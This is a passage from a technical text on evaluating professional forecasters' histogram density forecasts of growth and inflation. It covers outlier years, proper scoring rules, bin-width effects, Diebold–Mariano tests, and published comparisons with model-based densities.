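Including the omitted years raises Knüppel and Pavlova's average squared errors substantially but changes average disagreement much less. For growth at the three-quarter horizon, including 2020 raises the average squared error from 0.77 to 1.44. This implies an error of about 5.4 percentage points for 2020, which accounts for nearly half of the total squared error over 42 years. For inflation at the seven-quarter horizon, including 2022 raises the average from 1.06 to 1.62, which implies an error of about 5 percentage points for that year.

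Including such years makes the long-horizon histograms look even narrower relative to the width that was needed, so leaving them out is the cautious choice for showing overconfidence. But it would be a poor way to set the width of a density meant to cover extreme risks, because dropping the largest error after seeing it will always make thinner tails look sufficient.

Including 2022 reverses the result for inflation at short horizons, so that the histograms look too narrow at every horizon. This reversal is suspect. For the fourth-quarter round, the squared error rises from 0.08 to 0.25, which implies that the consensus mean missed by about 2.7 points in November 2022, when price data for three quarters were already out. GDP prices rose by about 7 percent that year, far above the lower limit of the top bin, "4.0 or more". Knüppel and Pavlova assume that this bin ends at 5, so a panelist who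 put all their probability in it gets a mean of 4.5, whatever they expected. Most of the apparent error probably comes from this assumption.

The results of Ganics and colleagues are also sensitive to a few quarters. An appendix to their paper reports coverage rates consistent with an older sample of 79 outcomes, ending in early 2018. In that sample, the overlap mixture's 50 percent interval for inflation contained 63.3 percent of outcomes, which is significantly too many. With 11 more outcomes, which cover less than three separate years, the rate falls to 57.8 percent and is no longer significantly too high. For growth, the added outcomes lower the same mixture's coverage from 41.8 percent, which is not significantly different from 50 percent, to 40.0 percent, which is significantly too low.

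Their evaluation ends just before the inflation surge. Knüppel and Pavlova's averages include target years up to 2024, but only for calendar-year histograms. There appear to be no published tests of the one-year-ahead mixtures on outcomes from 2021 to 2025. Extending the sample to 2026Q3 would add 23 outcomes but fewer than six separate years. For some of the inflation outcomes, the histogram would also give only a lower limit for the PIT. If a panel puts a 30 percent probability on "4.0 or more" and inflation is 7 percent, the PIT is between 0.70 and 1, and the tail the analyst fitted determines whether the 90 percent interval contains the outcome.

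## Comparing accuracy with model densities

Calibration tests are a poor way to rank two forecasts because even a forecaster who ignores the news can pass them. Analysts therefore rank survey and model densities with scoring rules, which turn a forecast and its outcome into one number that analysts can average over many rounds.

### Four scores

The four scores below are all proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution they actually believe.

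The log score is the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, ln *f*(*y*), so it doesn't depend on the density at any other value. Higher scores are better, but some works, including *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), put a minus sign in front, so that lower is better.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole cumulative distribution *F*:

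CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*}]² d*x*

The term 1{*y* ≤ *x*} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below *x* and 0 otherwise. The score is in percentage points, lower is better, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. For a normal density with *z* = (*y* − μ)/σ, it is

σ {*z* [2Φ(*z*) − 1] + 2φ(*z*) − 1/√π}

where φ is the standard normal density.

The Brier score is the squared gap at one threshold *k*, [*F*(*k*) − 1{*y* ≤ *k*}]². It suits questions such as whether growth will be below 1 percent. The CRPS is the Brier score added up over all possible thresholds, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of a software package's documentation, explains. The ranked probability score (RPS) adds up the same squared gaps at the bin edges only:

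RPS = Σₖ (*P*ₖ − *D*ₖ)²

Here *P*ₖ is the forecast probability that the outcome falls in bin *k* or a lower bin, and *D*ₖ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The RPS needs no fitted curve, and *Scoring rules and survey density forecasts* (Boero, Smith and Wallis, 2011) favours it for surveys that collect histograms.

Suppose that in each of four rounds the survey density for growth is normal with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the model density has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Growth is 3.0 percent in three of the rounds and 1.0 percent in the other. The Brier score here evaluates the probability of growth below 1.5 percent, and the RPS uses the current growth bins.

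| Score | Survey, outcome 3.0 | Model, outcome 3.0 | Survey, outcome 1.0 | Model, outcome 1.0 | Survey, average | Model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.73 | −1.42 | −4.73 | −1.42 | −1.73 | −1.42 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.22 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| RPS (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.21 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

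When growth is 3.0, both densities have a PIT of 0.84, but the survey density scores better on every measure because it is more concentrated near the outcome. Over the four rounds, the survey scores better on the CRPS and the RPS, and the model scores better on the other two measures. The rankings differ because one outcome was three standard deviations below the survey's mean, and this miss affects the log score much more than the CRPS.

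*Scoring rules*, a page on the Alignment Forum, notes that the log score penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. If outcomes are normal, halving the correct standard deviation lowers the expected log score by 0.81, while doubling it lowers the score by only 0.32. The CRPS penalises underconfidence more, since halving the standard deviation worsens the expected score by 8 percent and doubling it worsens the score by 16 percent. Making a density a quarter too narrow worsens the expected CRPS by less than 2 percent. Large gaps in CRPS between two forecasts therefore usually come from differences in their centres.

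### How bins change the scores

For example, a forecaster has a normal density centred on 2.5 percent with a standard deviation of 1, and the outcome is 2.7. The forecaster copies this density accurately onto two different grids.

| | One-point bins | Half-point bins |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the bin with the outcome | 38.3% | 19.1% |
| Log of that probability | −0.96 | −1.65 |
| Log after dividing by the bin's width | −0.96 | −0.96 |
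| RPS | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| RPS with each term multiplied by the width | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Halving a bin's width roughly halves the probability in it, which lowers the log score by about ln 2, or 0.69, even if the forecast is unchanged. A researcher who compared binned log scores for GDP prices before and after 2014, when the bins were halved, could easily and wrongly conclude that the panel had become worse at forecasting. Dividing the probability by the bin's width before taking the logarithm removes this effect.

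The RPS is larger on the finer grid because that grid has more bin edges, and each edge adds a term to the sum. Multiplying each term by the bin width makes the sum approximate the CRPS, which is 0.25 for this forecast. If the bins are unequal, the analyst can multiply the term at each edge by the average width of the two bins it separates. Without such weights, a six-point bin on the pandemic growth grid would count no more than a one-point bin.

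A more serious problem for the log score arises when a forecast assigns zero probability to the bin that contains the outcome. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such round makes the average score minus infinity too. Replacing zeros with a small probability gives a finite score, but the result depends on the number chosen. In a sample of 40 rounds with one such zero, that round lowers the average by 0.12 with a floor of 1 percent and by 0.23 with a floor of 0.01 percent. An analyst who uses a floor should apply it to the model's probabilities too and try several values. Both the RPS and a fitted curve with unbounded tails avoid the problem, but with a fitted curve the score depends on the assumed tail.

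*Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better Than Those of Others?* (2020) points out that the log score of a histogram requires an assumption about how probability is spread within each bin. It also treats outcomes very close to a bin edge specially, because counting them wholly in one bin could be misleading.

The safest remedy is to sort the model's simulated paths into the survey's bins for each round and score both forecasts on those bins. The bin width then cancels out of the difference in log scores but not the difference in RPS, so rounds with narrow bins would still count for more in a long average of the RPS unless the analyst keeps weighting by bin width.

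The RPS does not distinguish between outcomes in the same open bin. On the present price grid, inflation of 4.1 percent and inflation of 7 percent give a forecast the same RPS. A model that predicted 7 percent inflation for 2022 would therefore score no better than one that put the same total probability on "4.0 or more" but almost all of it just above 4.

### Testing the difference

The Diebold–Mariano test asks whether a difference in average scores could be due to chance. For each round *t*, the analyst subtracts the model's score from the survey's to get *d*ₜ, and then divides the average difference by its standard error:

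DM = average *d* / standard error of the average

If the two forecasts are equally accurate in expectation, DM is approximately standard normal in a long sample. With CRPS differences, a value below −1.96 favours the survey at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test, and one above 1.96 favours the model. In the four-round example, the CRPS differences are −0.30 three times and 0.62 once. Their average is −0.07, its standard error is about 0.23 if the rounds are independent, and DM is −0.3. (One-year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap, so they need the robust standard errors described in the previous section.)

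A small DM value can mean that the forecasts are about equally accurate or that the sample is too short to tell, so the analyst should report a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy as well as a p-value. Whether the test is one-sided also matters, because a one-sided test of whether the survey is better cannot show that it is significantly worse.

### Separating the centre from the spread

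A lower CRPS doesn't show whether the winner had a better central forecast or a better idea of its own uncertainty. The simplest way to find out is to move one density sideways until both have the same mean, and then score them again. Doing this in both directions for the four-round example gives the following average CRPS values:

| | Survey's spread (0.5) | Model's spread (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey's mean (2.5) | 0.53 | 0.50 |
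| Model's mean (2.0) | 0.73 | 0.60 |

In the original comparison, the survey scored 0.53 and the model 0.60, where lower is better. But the model's wider spread scores better than the survey's spread, whichever of the two means is used. The survey won because of its mean, and its narrower spread made its score slightly worse. A central bank that had both forecasts should have used the survey's mean and the model's spread.

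Newer information also tends to improve the centre, so this exercise can't separate the effect of fresh data from that of good judgement. To separate them, the analyst can run the model twice, once with the data available before the survey and once with the data available a quarter later. If the survey's advantage disappears in the second run, the advantage probably came from having newer data.

### One-year-ahead densities

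Ganics and colleagues scored the five densities from their calibration tests on the same 90 outcomes. The mixtures again use normal curves.

| Density | CRPS, growth | CRPS, inflation | Brier score, growth of 1% or less | Brier score, inflation of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, estimated weights | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.072 | 0.124 |
| Mixture, overlap weights | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.076 | 0.115 |
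| BVAR | 1.06 | 0.44 | 0.096 | 0.140 |
| Past-error density | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.070 | 0.108 |
| Revision model | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.063 | 0.108 |

The mixture with estimated weights clearly beats the BVAR, with DM values of −2.07 for growth and −3.01 for inflation. As in the coverage tests, the standard errors allow for correlation only between neighbouring rounds. If the score differences were as persistent as the errors of overlapping forecasts can be, the DM values would shrink to about −1.4 for growth and −2 for inflation.

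The mixture's advantage over the BVAR must come mostly from where its densities are centred. The BVAR's CRPS for growth is 15 percent higher than the mixture's. With normal densities, a wrong spread alone would raise the CRPS that much only if it were about twice or a third of the correct one, and the BVAR's growth intervals had roughly the right coverage. Its inflation intervals were too narrow, but that probably accounts for less than 2 percent of the 26 percent gap for inflation. The larger cause was the bias in its inflation forecasts, noted in the previous section.

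Some of the survey's advantage in forecasting growth may come from its newer information. In the earlier example, half a quarter of extra news reduced the spread of four-quarter growth by 6 percent, which would explain less than half of the gap. The rest could come from the panel's better judgement or from the weakness of the BVAR. Because the BVAR is a small model, this result is little evidence of how the panel would compare with a larger one.

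The past-error density and the revision model are more informative benchmarks because their centres come from the same panel's point forecasts. They have the same timing as the mixture but do not use the histograms. Both have a slightly better CRPS than the mixture for growth and inflation, but none of the differences is significant. The results therefore give no evidence that respondents' stated probabilities improve on a spread calculated from past errors.

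This doesn't quite settle whether the stated spreads are worse. The mixture's centre comes from annual-average forecasts, while the other two densities use quarterly forecasts for the exact four quarters being predicted. The mixture may therefore have a less accurate centre but a more accurate spread. Shifting it so that its mean equals the chained point forecast, and rescoring it, would show whether it does.

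An insignificant difference is also only weak evidence of equal accuracy. For growth, the mixture's CRPS is 0.03 higher than the revision model's and the DM statistic is 0.91, which implies a standard error of about 0.03. The true difference could plausibly range from 0.03 in the mixture's favour to 0.09 against it. If the true difference is 0.03, an analyst would need roughly 170 years of quarterly surveys to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

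Ganics and colleagues say that their mixtures are never significantly worse than the alternatives. This is true of the CRPS results in the table, but much less so of the Brier scores. Their tests are one-sided, so they can detect only whether the mixture is significantly better. In a two-sided test, the revision model is significantly better than the mixture at predicting low growth (DM = 2.13), as they acknowledge. For low inflation, the overlap mixture (DM = 2.63), the past-error density (2.37) and the revision model (3.26) are all significantly better. Ganics and colleagues rightly warn that such events were very rare in the sample.

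The inflation results also show that better calibration does not always mean better accuracy. The estimated weights gave more uniform PITs than the overlap weights but slightly worse scores. Nearly all the estimated weight was on the current year, which may have given the density about the right width but a less accurate centre.

Opposite results in the two tails can cancel out in an overall CRPS. Ganics and colleagues therefore also calculated a weighted CRPS that emphasises chosen parts of the distribution, and concluded that the mixtures' performance was not confined to particular regions. The comparison with the past-error density for growth looks like an exception. The DM value is 0.16 overall, −2.22 with emphasis on the left tail and 1.46 with emphasis on the right. The negative value means that the mixture was better at describing weak growth, which policymakers may care about most.

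None of the densities was much use as an early warning of downturns. All of them reacted with a lag, and the BVAR missed the mild downturn of the early 2000s. The past-error density gave a fairly high probability of growth below 1 percent even in calm periods.

The sample also includes the pandemic. A miss of ten points in one round adds about 0.1 to an average CRPS over 90 rounds, more than most of the gaps in the table. But if all the densities miss by about the same amount, their scores rise together and the ranking hardly changes.

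### Calendar-year histograms against past errors

Clements (2018), in *Are macroeconomic density forecasts informative?*, compared the survey's calendar-year histograms with unconditional densities, which assume that uncertainty will stay at its past average. At the shortest horizons, the consensus histograms were no better than the unconditional densities for either growth or inflation, even though respondents should have an advantage there because they can take account of current conditions. Most individual respondents' histograms were also no better for inflation at those horizons. According to Ganics and colleagues, the densities based on past errors did particularly well for growth one quarter ahead and for inflation one to three quarters ahead.

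This fits the earlier finding that histograms for the current year are too wide late in the year. It also suggests that the problem is how respondents express their uncertainty, since their point forecasts are accurate at these horizons.

*Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better Than Those of Others?* compares individual respondents' scores with simulations in which all respondents have equal skill. In fourth-quarter rounds, the better forecasters had lower RPS than luck alone would usually produce. For growth forecasts in first-quarter rounds, the differences between respondents were consistent with luck. A model could therefore be more accurate than the average respondent in a fourth-quarter round but less accurate than the best respondents.

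Krüger and Plett compared the consensus histograms with their own intervals based on past errors, using 320 forecasts for each variable and target years from 1981 to 2022. They scored 80 percent intervals with the interval score, which is the interval's length plus a penalty of ten times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. A lower score is better. An interval from 1 to 3 percent scores 2 if growth is 2.5 percent and 4 if growth is 3.2 percent. The past-error figures below use interval limits averaged across the three versions of their method.

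| | Coverage | Average length | Average penalty for misses | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, past errors | 76.9% | 2.26 | 1.81 | 4.07 |
| Growth, histograms | 85.9% | 2.97 | 1.51 | 4.48 |
| Inflation, past errors | 78.4% | 1.25 | 1.41 | 2.66 |
| Inflation, histograms | 85.9% | 2.25 | 1.10 | 3.35 |

The histogram intervals score worse because they are longer. For inflation, they are one point longer on average, and their lower penalty for misses offsets only 0.31 of this. The difference is largest at short horizons.

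Krüger and Plett tested each of the eight horizons separately, with 36 to 42 observations at each, and adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. The past-error intervals were significantly better at the three shortest horizons for growth and at four of the five shortest for inflation. The differences at the other horizons were not significant. Other ways of calculating the standard errors gave much higher p-values for growth but similar ones for inflation, so the inflation result is more robust.

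Averaging respondents' probabilities is probably not the main reason for the loss of accuracy. Disagreement between respondents might explain the intervals' extra length, so Krüger and Plett averaged respondents' quantiles instead. The intervals became shorter but missed the outcome more often, and their scores hardly changed.

Two features of the comparison favour the past-error method. First, Krüger and Plett estimated the intervals for each year from the errors of all the other years, including later ones. The interval for 1985, for example, used errors from the much calmer decades that followed, which no forecaster could have known at the time. This was sensible with so few years, but a real-time comparison would be closer to what a user faces. Second, the past-error intervals are centred on the panel's point forecasts, while the histograms have their own centres. Centring the histograms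 on the point forecasts too would show how much of the loss comes from their width.

Evidence from the euro area is mixed. A 2017 study by Krüger, which Clark and colleagues cite, found that the ECB survey's histograms performed about as well as distributions built from survey forecast errors. *How Informative are the Subjective Density Forecasts of Macroeconomists?* found that the individual ECB densities did somewhat better against crude benchmarks for GDP growth than for inflation.

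### What histograms add to point forecasts

Clark, Ganics and Mertens (2022) asked whether the histograms improve a model that already uses the panel's point forecasts and their past errors. They first sorted the model's simulated paths into the survey's bins and compared the RPS of the resulting histograms with that of the survey's histograms for annual GDP growth. They left out the current-year histograms, which did much worse than the model.

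For forecasts of the next calendar year, the ratio of the two scores was very close to 1 over the full sample from 1992. But the model did better until about the Great Recession, and the survey did better from then until the pandemic. From 2009 to 2016, the survey's advantage was larger for forecasts two and three years ahead than for the next year.

Clark and colleagues attribute the survey's later success mainly to where its histograms were centred. At the longer horizons, the histograms' means were inconsistent with the panel's own point forecasts. The means were lower, and they happened to be closer to the outcome because the recovery was slower than the point forecasts implied. So even though the comparison was between two histograms, the survey's better result is only weak evidence about the accuracy of its stated uncertainty.

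They then tilted the model's distribution to match the histograms. The next table shows the CRPS for quarterly GDP growth from 1992 to 2016, divided by the CRPS of the untilted model with changing volatility. A ratio below 1 is an improvement.

| Quarters ahead | Changing volatility, tilted | Constant volatility | Constant volatility, tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
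| 8 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.05 |

Tilting improved the model with changing volatility by at most 2 percent at any horizon, and none of the gains was significant. The gains were larger for the model with constant volatility, which suggests that the histograms contain some information about when uncertainty is high. But a model of past revisions captures more of that information. In the short period from 2009 to 2016, tilting improved both point and density forecasts of growth by about 5 percent, which again suggests that it gave the distributions a better centre.

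For inflation, tilting made the forecasts roughly 3 to 5 percent less accurate, probably because it raised the centre of the forecasts while inflation tended to be lower than expected. Tilting only to the histograms' variance would be a fairer test of the uncertainty stated in the histograms.

This test is also limited because tilting would probably produce only small gains even if respondents judged their annual uncertainty well. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues tilted the constant-volatility model to the annual probabilities of their own changing-volatility model. The tilted forecasts of quarterly growth were still much less accurate than those of the changing-volatility model. Annual bins thus convey only part of what a forecaster knows about individual quarters, even when the probabilities come from a good model.

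The pandemic affects the root mean squared error more than the CRPS. For growth one quarter ahead, extending the sample from 2016 to 2022 raises the root mean squared error from 1.98 to 4.52, but the CRPS only from 1.09 to 1.51. A ranking based on squared errors would largely depend on a few pandemic quarters.

### Could the bins have decided the contests?

Knüppel and Pavlova's warning about bin widths also applies to these comparisons. They list work by Ganics and colleagues, Clements's 2018 study, and work by Clark and colleagues among the research affected. Scoring both forecasts on the same bin edges does not solve the problem, because the bins still influence what respondents report.

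The likely size of the effect depends on how wide the density was to begin with. For a normal density that had the correct spread, the narrowing of about a third that follows from halving the bins raises the expected CRPS by about 3 percent. If the density was 47 percent too wide, the same narrowing makes it about right and lowers the CRPS by about 4 percent. (In a consensus, the effect is smaller because disagreement does not shrink with the bins.)

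For growth, an effect of 3 or 4 percent is as large as the gaps between the mixtures and the revision model, so the form of the questionnaire could have determined their ranking. This effect is much too small to explain the BVAR's losses.

Bin width may matter more in the Krüger–Plett comparison. About a quarter of the rounds had two-point price bins, over half had one-point bins and the rest had half-point bins. If the elasticity of 0.56 applied to the whole interval, half-point bins in every round would have cut the average length of the histograms' inflation intervals from 2.25 to about 1.45. The real reduction would be smaller because part of the length comes from disagreement among forecasters. The histogram intervals would still be longer than those based on past errors, which average 1.25, but much of the difference could disappear.

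Changes in bin width are less of a concern for the growth results of Clark and colleagues up to 2016, because all the growth histograms from 1992 to early 2020 had one-point bins. The reported spreads may still have been wrong for that whole period, but a change in bin width can't explain why the survey improved relative to the model after 2009. The inflation bins changed in 2014, so inflation results before and after that date need separate averages.

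An analyst can check any of these rankings by applying the earlier correction for bin width with several elasticities, including zero, and repeating the scoring each time. If the ranking changes with the elasticity, we can't tell from the scores whether the forecasters or the model judged uncertainty better.
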